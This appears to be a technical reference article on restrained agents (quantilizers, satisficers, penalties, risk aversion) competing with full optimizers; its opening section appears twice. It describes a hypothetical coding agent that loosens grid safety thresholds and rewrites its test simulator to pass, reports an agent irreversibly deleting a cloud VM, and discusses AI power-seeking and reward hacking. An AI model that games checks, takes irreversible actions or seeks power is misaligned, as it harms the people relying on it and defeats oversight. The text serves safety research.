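# Cautious and impact-limited agents in contests with full optimizers

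## What it means for a cautious agent to lose to an optimizer

In artificial intelligence and economics, the usual model of a rational agent is a maximizer. Its objective assigns a score to every outcome, and it takes the available action it expects to score highest. A full optimizer is an agent that does this with no other limit. Researchers who worry about what a very capable full optimizer would do have proposed several ways to limit one. It could choose at random among good plans, settle for a plan that is good enough, be penalized for disturbing its surroundings, or avoid gambles. A restrained agent is any agent built in one of these ways.

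A restrained agent might be safer on its own, but somebody else may be running an agent without the restraint. If the unrestrained agent reliably wins, the cautious side loses its market, territory or computer network, and the world gets the maximizer anyway. If it doesn't reliably win, there is much less reason to worry about competition. Whether it does seems to depend on what the restraint takes away, what kind of contest the two agents are in, and what counts as losing.

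### Why hold an optimizer back at all

The case for restraint starts from mistakes in the objective. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so designers give a system a proxy that roughly tracks what they want. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how optimization amplifies small differences between the stated goal and the real one. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) traces a stronger form of the idea to a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky: if you slightly alter an accurate description of human values and optimize the world for the altered version, the result may be worth little by the original values.

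*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a utility company that has a coding agent maintain the software for its electricity grid. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A strong enough optimizer therefore loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. It gets an excellent score, but its changes put the grid on course for a blackout. An incompetent agent in the same job would do little damage, because it would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

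Marklund and colleagues claim that, in complex environments, catastrophe comes from competence. They prove that an objective safe enough for a very capable maximizer would need to contain an impractically large amount of information about the designers' preferences. Their main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A second theorem assumes that this knowledge carries over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and gives a similar but usually weaker bound. Real preferences have more structure than either theorem allows, so I'd treat the proof as a reason to take the problem seriously, not as an estimate of its size.

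## What it means for a cautious agent to lose to an optimizer

In artificial intelligence and economics, the usual model of a rational agent is a maximizer. It has an objective that scores every outcome, and it takes the available action it expects to score highest. A maximizer with no other limit is a full optimizer. Researchers who worry about what a very capable full optimizer would do have proposed several ways to restrain one. It could choose at random among good plans, settle for a plan that is good enough, lose points for disturbing its surroundings, or avoid gambles. Here, a restrained agent is one built in any of these ways.

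A restrained agent might be safer taken alone, but it may have to compete with an agent that someone else runs without the restraint. If the unrestrained agent reliably wins, the careful side loses its market, territory or computer network, and the world still ends up with the maximizer. This worry is much weaker if the unrestrained agent doesn't reliably win. Whether it does seems to depend on what exactly the restraint takes away, what sort of contest the two agents are in, and what counts as losing.

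### Why hold an optimizer back at all

The case for restraint starts from mistakes in the objective. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so designers give a system a proxy that roughly tracks what they want. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how optimization amplifies small differences between the stated goal and the real one. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 2009, with a stronger claim that if an accurate description of human values is slightly altered and the world is optimized for the altered version, the result will not be valuable by the original standard.

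*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a utility company that has a coding agent maintain its electricity grid software. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A strong enough optimizer loosens the thresholds to prevent these shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. It gets an excellent score while putting the grid at serious risk of a blackout. An incompetent agent would do little damage in the same job, because it would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

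Marklund and colleagues also prove, under stated conditions, that an objective safe enough for a very capable maximizer would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about the designers' preferences. Their main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. A second theorem assumes that similar outcomes fall into groups, and that knowing how good one outcome is reveals how good the others in its group are. It gives a similar but usually weaker bound. Real preferences probably have more structure than either theorem assumes, so the results are a reason to take the problem seriously but don't reliably show how large it is.

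Harder optimization does not always backfire. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the effect depends on rare, extreme cases. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors in the proxy, optimizing harder keeps helping. As large errors become more common than good outcomes, it becomes useless and then harmful. Designers rarely know which situation they are in, and restraint helps limit the damage if large errors are more common.

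### Four kinds of restraint

A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the best. It starts with a base distribution, a trusted range of ordinary actions, such as those a human would take. The agent ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top slice (the best tenth, say) and draws one, favouring actions that are more probable in the base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed this at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, even if doing so causes a crash. If human traders hardly ever set out to crash the market, a quantilizer built on their behaviour will seldom do so either. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random draw is very likely safe,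 while a search that optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing from only the bad ones.

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold and then stops searching. If told to earn 5% a year, it takes the first plan that it expects to earn 5%. Proponents hope this avoids bizarre plans, which they expect to turn up mostly in the search for the last bit of score. But a satisficer may still accept a bizarre plan that reaches the threshold. For example, MIRI mentions that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

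A side-effect penalty is a term that designers subtract from an agent's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires. They measure the change against a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is needed because an objective that mentions only the task gives no weight to anything else. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test of AI agents on business software, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which nobody can undo. The mistake points to a weakness of penalties, which can only deter harm that the agent foresees.

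Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes that companies train systems to take $40 for sure over a half chance of $100. The proposal accepts that a system may end up with the wrong goals, and tries to make it willing to cooperate for little in return. An AI that is indifferent to risk, and believes it has a 50% chance of seizing all the universe's resources, would want more than half of them in exchange for cooperating. A sufficiently risk-averse one would settle for a small amount that it was fairly sure to receive. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained language models towards this disposition in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), and they point out that designers may still want the agent to take the gamble if the sure amount were only $5.

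### What the restraint takes away

All of these can cost an agent something in a contest, but they cost it different things, which are easy to confuse.

Three trading programs might each earn less than the same unrestrained rival for different reasons. The first has fewer permitted actions because it may not sell short. The second has the rival's options and is just as clever, but it has different preferences over outcomes and turns down bets with large swings. The third has the rival's options and preferences but does less search, examining a hundred plans where the rival examines a million. Only the third is worse at finding good trades. The second may be doing exactly what its owners asked for, and comparing average profits judges it by the rival's preferences. The ban on short selling can reduce the first program's profits only on days when selling short would have paid.

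A quantilizer can search as hard as a maximizer and rank plans just as well, but it can't simply take its top choice, and it rarely takes plans that are unlikely under the base distribution. A satisficer searches less. Side-effect penalties and risk aversion change the agent's preferences, although a large enough penalty works like a ban. In practice, these categories overlap. Marklund and colleagues interpret two common techniques, keeping a trained system close to a base model and stopping its training early, as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment.

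The distinction matters for a well-known objection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses agents that optimize less strongly and predicts a "significant performance cost", because the limit restricts all planning and execution. It questions whether the added safety would justify the lost performance. That seems right for an agent that plans less well, but the paper is more favorable to limiting only how far ahead an agent's training rewards it for planning.

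The objection is much weaker against changing an agent's preferences. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that valuing each extra dollar less than the last describes how an agent chooses between gambles, and implies nothing about how hard it will work for the next dollar. Hedge fund traders are mostly risk-averse about their own money, but their employers structure bonuses so that they take more risk with the fund's money. It is an empirical question whether trained AI systems would separate caution from effort this cleanly.

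Losing an option can sometimes improve the best result an agent can reach against an opponent who reacts, because the opponent plans around what the agent can do. This can never happen when an agent is choosing alone.

### How contests differ

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Poker between two players is zero-sum if the house takes no cut. In a general-sum game, the total can grow or shrink, so both sides can gain, as in trade, or lose, as in war.

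In matching pennies, one of the smallest zero-sum games, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, Even wins 1 from Odd; otherwise Odd wins 1 from Even. If Even plays heads 60% of the time and Odd notices, Odd can play tails every round. Even then wins 40% of rounds and loses 60%, an average loss of 0.2 per round. Always playing tails is Odd's best response, the strategy that earns the most against what the other player is doing. Even's security level is −0.2, the average payoff that Even's strategy guarantees against the worst the opponent can do.

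If Even plays heads and tails equally often, no strategy of Odd's can push the average below zero. Odd can guarantee zero in the same way, so zero is the value of the game. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, explain that one player can guarantee an expected gain of at least the value, and the other an expected loss of at most the value, even if each knows the other's strategy. John von Neumann proved that every finite zero-sum game has a value. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. It is 0.2 for the 60/40 player and zero for the 50/50 player.

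Safety of this kind has a price when the opponent is weak. Say Odd carelessly plays heads 60% of the time:

| Even's strategy | Average payoff against this careless Odd | Worst-case average payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 50%, tails 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 60%, tails 40% | +0.04 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always heads | +0.2 | −1 | 1 |

Always playing heads is the best response to the careless opponent, but if Odd was only pretending to be careless, Odd can switch to tails and win every round. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on programs that adapt to their opponents in games such as poker, describes the same trade-off. Equilibrium play is safe but may win less than it could, while a best response to a mistaken picture of the opponent can be highly exploitable. In matching pennies, equilibrium play means flipping a fair coin, and even a full optimizer cannot average more than zero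 against it. A restrained agent becomes exploitable in this game if its restraint makes it favor one side of the coin and its rival can work out which.

These ideas carry over only partly to general-sum games. A rival pursuing its own payoff won't necessarily choose whatever hurts you most, so a strategy's security level can be much lower than the payoff it actually gets.

Other contests depend more on strength, such as money, soldiers or computing power, than on concealment. A contest function converts both sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. The simplest divides a side's own strength by the total, so an agent with strength 90 facing a rival with strength 100 wins 90/190 of the time, or about 47%. In a contest that the stronger side always wins, the same agent never wins. Raising both strengths to some power before dividing describes the cases in between. At a power of 10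 the agent wins about 26% of the time, and at a power of 30 about 4%, although its handicap is still 10%. How often the two sides meet also matters. A firm can stay in business by winning 47% of the contracts in its industry, but a 47% chance of surviving a single decisive war is terrible.

### Three ways to lose

"The restrained agent loses" can mean at least three things:

- It gets a lower payoff than its rival.
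- It gets a lower payoff than an unrestrained agent would have got in the same seat.
- It fails to protect what it was supposed to protect.

An agent can finish behind its rival without earning less than an unrestrained agent would have in its place, and it can earn less without finishing behind. An agent that starts a game from a hopeless position will finish behind whether or not it is restrained, so the gap between the players is poor evidence of the effect of restraint. In matching pennies, a player who chooses by flipping a fair coin never falls behind on average, but it also averages zero against a careless opponent from whom an unrestrained player could have earned 0.2 a round.

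A cautious agent can score worse than an optimizer and still protect against catastrophe. Suppose two electric utilities compete on their outage figures, and only one lets a maximizer loosen its safety thresholds. The other reports more outages than its rival, and more than it would have with a maximizer of its own, but only its grid is still protected against a catastrophic blackout. If its customers leave for the utility with the better figures, though, that protection covers few people.

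It also matters whose preferences define the payoff. Marklund and colleagues show that, however little information designers can supply, some combination of proxy and restraint lets an agent serve their real preferences better than an agent that knows nothing about those preferences or its environment. They also acknowledge that constraining an agent limits how much value it can produce. Their model has one agent and no rivals, so we can't infer from it whether the same agent would survive competition. Poker programs, trading systems and governments in nuclear crises do face rivals, and judging how well restraint serves them requires all three meanings of losing.

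## A quantilizer against a maximizer

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper defines a quantilizer precisely. Given a base distribution D over actions, the agent considers only the best-scoring actions whose combined probability under D is a chosen fraction q. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.) The agent keeps the proportions these actions have under D, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all other actions get probability zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a quantilizer with q = 1 imitates D, while one with q close to 0 picks the best action that has any probability under D. A maximizer can also choose actions that have zero probability under D.

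Suppose a firm's human traders place a certain kind of ruinous order once in 100,000 trades. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, based on their behaviour, places that order at most once in 10,000 trades, however highly it rates the order. A maximizer that rates the order above its alternatives places it every time.

### The guarantee

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does. It can be any number from zero up, and the designers don't need to know it. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. This is never more than D(a)/q, so multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

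Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution D. According to MIRI, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of D, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of D.

No other rule with the same protection gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Suppose an adversary sees the designers' rule for choosing actions and then picks the cost function, subject only to D having some fixed, small expected cost. If the rule makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, the adversary can put all the cost on that action, and the agent's expected cost is then more than 1/q times D's. A rule that keeps expected cost within 1/q times D's for every such cost function therefore has to cap each action's probability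 at D(a)/q. To get the highest expected score under those caps, a rule gives the best action all the probability its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does. A maximizer puts all its probability on one action, so if D takes that action one time in a million, the adversary can make the maximizer's expected cost a million times D's.

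This reasoning covers only hidden losses. Carey extends it to cases where the designers' objective can also miss benefits. If hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden losses do, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization, not from a quantilizer in between. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

### What a live opponent can do to it

The adversary in the proof is in one way weaker than a real rival, because it can't change the base distribution's expected cost. A rival trading firm can raise that cost by studying how human traders behave and trading ahead of their usual orders, so that orders that used to be nearly harmless start to lose money. The quantilizer's expected cost is still at most 1/q times the base distribution's, but that limit is now higher.

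Suppose action scores under D are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a quantilizer averages 1 − q/2, and D has an average hidden cost of 0.02. The quantilizer's true result then averages at least 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q. The last column of the table gives this lower bound when a rival has raised D's average hidden cost to 0.18.

| q | Average score | Guaranteed result, base cost 0.02 | Guaranteed result, base cost 0.18 |
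|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.85 |

At the lower cost, 0.2 is the best setting. Once the rival has moved, that setting guarantees nothing, and the designers would do best to raise it to 0.6, most of the way back to imitating people. At a base cost of 0.5 they should imitate people completely, and even then the guarantee is zero. The best response to the rival may well be an unusual action, which a quantilizer can seldom take.

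Quantilizers have a related weakness even without an opponent. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that they do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The base distribution may look fine on average because large harms and large benefits cancel out, but a quantilizer can multiply the harms by ten without multiplying the benefits. Ordinary decisions in wars and financial panics seem to have stakes like that.

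Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the agent quantilizes each round separately, a particular sequence of T actions can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it was under D. With q = 0.1, that is a factor of a million after six rounds. This matters when harm comes from a combination of actions. If the harm from each round simply adds up, the expected total is at most 1/q times what it would be under D, because the same limit applies to each round. But suppose a fraudster asks a bank for one loan a day for six days, and the loans are harmless individually but would together ruin the bank. Human loan officers would approve each with a 10% chance, so they would approve all six about one time in a million. If the fraudster can make each loan look like the best use of the bank's money that day, a 0.1-quantilizer approves all six every time.

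Designers could instead have the agent quantilize once, over plans for the entire contest. This brings the factor back down to 1/q, but the agent has only a single factor of ten for the whole contest. If it spreads that factor evenly over 100 moves, it can make each move it prefers about 2.3% more likely than it would be for a human. It could also use the whole factor on one move and imitate people for the other 99. Neither option sounds promising against a maximizer that picks every move freely.

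### How often it wins a contest of strength

A quantilizer's disadvantage in a contest depends on how much better the best plans are than the merely good ones. In the simplest contest function, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might compete under this rule against a rival that picks the strongest of a million plans.

First suppose that the strength of plans is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The top tenth runs from 0.9 to 1, so the quantilizer's plans average 0.95, while the maximizer's plan is almost exactly 1. The quantilizer still wins about 49% of the time, so in this case its safety barely lowers its chance of winning.

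Now suppose that strength follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, in which a few plans are far stronger than the rest. The share of plans with strength above s is 1/s², so one plan in 100 is stronger than 10 and one in a million is stronger than 1,000. The top tenth begins at about 3.2 and averages about 6.3. The best of a million plans has a strength of about 1,000, so the quantilizer wins about 0.6% of the time.

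| Strength of plans | Quantilizer's average | Maximizer | Quantilizer wins, by share of strength | Quantilizer wins, if the stronger side always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 49% | almost never |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 6.3 | about 1,000 | 0.6% | almost never |

A thin tail doesn't help the quantilizer in a contest that the stronger side always wins. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of a million plans has to draw the best of 100,000 to tie with the maximizer.

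Designers could lower q to help the quantilizer compete. In the Pareto case, it needs a q of about 1 in 62,500 to win about 30% of its contests. It would then average half the maximizer's strength, but the bound on its hidden harm would rise from 10 times that of the base distribution to 62,500 times, which guarantees little safety.

Which case is more realistic probably varies by field. Bids to resurface a road can't differ much, since every contractor buys similar asphalt and labour. Attacks on computer networks look more like the Pareto case, because a single undiscovered flaw may give access to every machine of some type while most other attempts fail.

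The heavy tail may also be in the agents' estimates rather than in the plans. If the plan that seems 1,000 strong does so only because of a scoring error, the maximizer enters the contest with a plan of ordinary strength or worse, which is another case of Goodhart's law. A quantilizer loses badly to a maximizer when the extreme plans really are that good and the maximizer can identify them.

### When the limit costs nothing

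In zero-sum games, limiting how far an agent can deviate from the base distribution does not worsen its results if a fairly simple condition holds. The argument is a short derivation made for this reference, not a published theorem.

Suppose an agent is capped like a quantilizer, so it can give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's base probability. It picks the mixture with the highest security level the caps allow. Without caps, that mixture would be a minimax strategy, whose security level equals the value of the game. If a minimax strategy fits within the caps, the agent can play it and guarantee the full value. Otherwise the agent can only guarantee less, because no other strategy guarantees the full value.

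In one example game, the agent has a usual and an unusual move, and its opponent has two moves. The agent's payoff from the usual move is 0 against the opponent's first move and −1 against the second. Its payoff from the unusual move is −1 against the first and +3 against the second.

| How often the agent plays the unusual move | Average against the first move | Average against the second move | Guarantee |
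|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 20% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 100% | −1 | +3 | −1 |

The minimax strategy plays the unusual move 20% of the time, and the value of the game is −0.2. If humans play the unusual move 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can play it at most 10% of the time, and the best value it can guarantee falls to −0.6. If humans play it 2% of the time, the limit rises to 20% and the guarantee returns to −0.2.

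Human play is often close enough to the minimax strategy for a quantilizer to adopt that strategy. In matching pennies, if humans play heads 60% of the time and tails 40%, the minimax strategy plays tails 50% of the time, or 1.25 times as often as humans do. In a single round, the quantilizer's cap allows this for any q up to 0.8. But to play the fair coin in each of 100 rounds under a single cap on the whole sequence, the cap would have to allow the agent to make the rarest sequence, all tails, 1.25^100 (about five billion) times as likely as it is in human play.

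The derivation also assumes that the agent chooses its mixture with the opponent in mind. Taylor's quantilizer instead ranks actions by expected score, which in a game depends on a forecast of the opponent's move. If it expects the opponent's first move, it always plays the usual move, and an opponent who knows this can hold it to −1. A looser cap can even lower the quantilizer's guaranteed score. Suppose humans play the unusual move 5% of the time, which makes the cap 50%. A quantilizer that expects the opponent's second move then plays the unusual move half the time, and its guarantee drops to −0.5. An agent that maximizes its security level still plays the unusual move 20% of the time and keeps its guarantee of −0.2. So the cap itself may be harmless even in games where an ordinary quantilizer does badly.

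A softer kind of limit charges the agent for straying from the base distribution instead of capping each action. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a))

The KL divergence of the strategy P from D is the logarithm of how many times likelier P makes an action than D does, averaged over the actions P takes. It is zero when P and D are the same, and infinite if P ever takes an action that D never takes. Developers commonly use a penalty of this kind when they train language models on human feedback.

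Suppose the agent maximizes its security level minus t times its strategy's KL divergence from the base distribution D. Let m be the minimax strategy and v the value of the game. Playing m would score v − t·KL(m‖D), so the strategy the agent chooses must score at least that much. Because KL divergence is never negative, the chosen strategy's security level is at most t·KL(m‖D) below v.

In the example with a 1% base probability, that divergence is about 0.43, so at t = 0.1 the agent gives up at most 0.043. It actually gives up nothing, because until t reaches about 1.25, moving away from the minimax strategy's 20% would lower its guaranteed payoff by more than it would reduce the penalty. Under the hard cap, the agent gave up 0.4 in the same game. But the softer limit protects less. Its agent plays the unusual move 20 times as often as humans do, so any hidden harm from that move would occur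 at 20 times the human rate, compared with at most 10 times for the capped agent.

The exact form of the penalty matters too. Carey warns about agents that add a score for optimization to a score for imitation and take the single action with the highest total. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, D gives any single action zero probability, and there is no limit to how badly such an agent can do.

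### Tests on learning systems

Carey ran early tests of quantilizers in 2019 on three simple control tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In the first, a car in a valley between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a simulated hopping robot should move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game with the ordinary score as the proxy, which a player can drive up by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table forever. Carey collected human demonstrations (901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball), ranked them by the proxy, and trained networks to imitate only the highest-ranked fraction.

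In all three tasks, agents that maximized the proxy got high proxy scores but did badly at the real task. The robot, for instance, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers always did better than the maximizers, but they didn't always beat agents that imitated all the demonstrations. The robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but the car and pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theory gives a guarantee only for pinball, so the results don't match it very well. One reason may be that the proof applies to the exact slice of demonstrations a network learns from, which the trained network only approximates.

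Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, like a household robot that finds it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower. They show that quantilizing can help when high-reward situations far outnumber corrupt ones. If 1,000 situations seem excellent and 10 of them are corrupt, an agent that picks among them at random lands in a corrupt one 1% of the time, while a maximizer may head straight for one. An opponent could undermine this assumption by planting decoys, which are corrupt situations that seem excellent. If it added 1,000 of them, the agent picking at random would land in a corrupt situation about half the time.

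More recent work studies best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model trained to predict quality scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The system can only return an answer that appears among the N attempts, so no answer is more than N times as likely as it would be from the language model alone. The earlier cost guarantee therefore holds with N in place of 1/q.

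Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that best-of-N is widely used, although recent theory has suggested that it is statistically suboptimal and open to reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy at the expense of the real aim). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces reward hacking to scoring models that are accurate only on typical answers. Earlier work tried to keep the choice of answers close to the original model's distribution. This paper instead lowers the scores of atypical answers before the system chooses, so those answers need a much higher original score to win.

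*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes the drawback of that kind of pessimism. Best-of-N is optimistic and prone to reward hacking, but methods that stay close to the original model often limit the exploration needed to find very good answers. This is the same thin-tail and heavy-tail problem, with a faulty judge instead of a rival. A system that avoids every atypical answer will avoid the rare mistake that looks like a plan of strength 1,000, but it will also miss the rare plan that really is that strong.

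In all of this work, a single agent faces a flawed score. The maximizers lost in Carey's tasks because the proxy was inaccurate, but many contests have a much better one. A chess program, for example, has a nearly perfect measure of whether it won. Nobody seems to have run a quantilizer against a maximizer over many rounds where both could see the true score. The case that quantilizers lose such contests therefore rests on arithmetic like the Pareto example, and the case that they can compete with maximizers rests on the zero-sum derivation.

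### Whether anyone can build one

An author of *Risk-Averse AIs* told a reader of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. *Quantilization*, a page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the theory first appeared, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Best-of-N sampling is a partial answer because it needs no special training, but it takes more compute as q shrinks. The Pareto quantilizer with a 30% chance of winning would have to write and score 62,500 plans for each decision. Best-of-N sampling also doesn't settle where the trusted distribution comes from, a question Demski and Garrabrant ask about every quantilizer. A language model's behavior is only as safe as the text and training behind it. And a distribution that predicts people very accurately can leave the quantilizer little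 choice. If a human in some situation would do one thing 99% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer does the same thing at least 90% of the time, and a rival can plan around that.

Demski and Garrabrant also worry that loosening the risk limit will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Competition makes this problem much worse. A company that is losing 99% of its contracts to a maximizer will want to lower q, and each reduction will probably look fine because the rare disaster hasn't happened yet. The limit can also loosen without anyone changing q. If developers retrain a system six times, and each time allow a tenfold deviation from the latest version, they allow a millionfold deviation from the original.

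Choosing at random among good plans doesn't remove the tendency to acquire resources. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the tendency to seek power extends beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures. If many of the plans in the top tenth involve acquiring money or computing power, a quantilizer will often draw one of them. That would help it against a maximizer but somewhat reduce the safety it was built for.

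Finally, a quantilizer might hand the contest over to another agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it has no special reason to preserve its own restraint when it improves itself or builds a new agent. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. That depends on how often people delegate to maximizers at the time. In a market where one manager in ten already leaves such decisions to a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks delegation first will delegate every time.

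## Satisficers and imitators in repeated games

A quantilizer has to rank its options, but a satisficer can skip most of that work because it stops at the first option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for this alternative to maximizing, since people and firms rarely have the time or information to find the best option. In a repeated two-player game, a satisficer can simply repeat its last action if the payoff reached its aspiration, which is the payoff it counts as good enough, and switch otherwise. This rule doesn't predict what the opponent will do, so it looks easy for a rival that plans ahead to exploit.

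### Good enough in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

Two satisficers with an aspiration of 2 settle on cooperation whatever their first moves are. If both cooperate, each gets 3 and neither switches. If both defect, each gets 1 and both switch to cooperating. If only one defects, the cooperator gets 0 and switches, so both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after that.

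Against a rival that always defects, the same satisficer switches moves after every round, getting 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects. It averages 0.5, which is less than the rival's average of 3 and less than the 1 that an unrestrained agent would get in its place by always defecting.

The table shows how the long-run averages depend on the aspiration. In the last two columns, the satisficer starts by cooperating.

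| Aspiration | Two satisficers that start by cooperating | Two satisficers that start by defecting | Satisficer against a constant defector | The constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 each | 1 each | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 each | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 each | 3 each | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 each | 2 each | 0.5 | 3 |

Lowering the aspiration from 2 to 1 protects the satisficer from the defector, because it now accepts the payoff of 1 from mutual defection and keeps defecting. But two such satisficers that start by defecting never stop. If the aspiration is raised to 4 instead, mutual cooperation is no longer good enough, so the pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player averages only 2.

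Unlike a constant defector, a full optimizer plans ahead, but it still can't average more than 3 per round in the long run against the satisficer with an aspiration of 2. It can defect and get 5, but then the satisficer defects too. The quickest way to get the satisficer cooperating again is to defect a second time, for 1. Those two rounds total 6, the same as two rounds of mutual cooperation.

If the game might end after any round, this tie breaks in favor of exploitation, because the optimizer gets the 5 points before the 1. When the chance of ending is 10% per round, constant defection earns the optimizer an expected 31.1 points and cooperation earns it 30. The satisficer gets 30 points if the optimizer cooperates but only 4.7 if it defects, so it can lose most of its payoff even though the optimizer gains only about 1 point.

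A satisficer that has an aspiration of 1 and starts by cooperating is harder to exploit. The optimizer can get 5 once, but at most 1 per round from then on, so it does better by cooperating whenever the chance of another round is above 50%. But a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good, while a pair with an aspiration of 2 would be cooperating again two rounds later.

Planning ahead can also hurt the planners. If two perfectly rational players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start, so they defect and get 1 in every round. Mor and Rosenschein show in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a small limit on computation can prevent this. In their model the game lasts for a fixed time, and each comparison a player makes uses some of it. A player who wants to defect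 only at the very end has to keep count, and the delay reveals its plan to a partner who punishes any departure from cooperation. They also find that letting players leave their partners strengthens the cooperators. A cooperative player can then force its partner to cooperate, whereas without that option a player who refuses to cooperate can force its partner to defect.

### Aspirations that follow experience

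Aspirations can also change with experience. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) study two satisficers who play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and coordination games, and whose aspirations adjust to the payoffs they have been getting. A player whose payoff falls short of their aspiration switches actions with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall, and rare random shocks move the aspirations. They prove that both players end up cooperating most of the time if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough.

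Slow adjustment helps because aspirations stay high for a while after cooperation breaks down. Suppose both players have cooperated for so long that their aspirations are close to 3, and then a shock leads one of them to defect. Soon both are defecting and getting 1, which is far below their aspirations, so they keep switching until they cooperate again. If their aspirations had dropped quickly, they might have settled for 1.

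The theorem applies when both players are satisficers, so it doesn't cover a satisficer playing an optimizer. A satisficer that lowers its aspiration slowly does badly against a constant defector. For example, suppose a satisficer starts with an aspiration of 3, moves it 1% of the way towards its latest payoff each round, and switches actions whenever its payoff is below its aspiration. The aspiration takes about 160 rounds to fall to 1, and until then the satisficer averages 0.5 per round. If it moves 10% of the way each round, the fall takes only about 15 rounds. An agent that adjusts quickly is hard to exploit for long, but it may give up on a partner that would have returned to cooperation.

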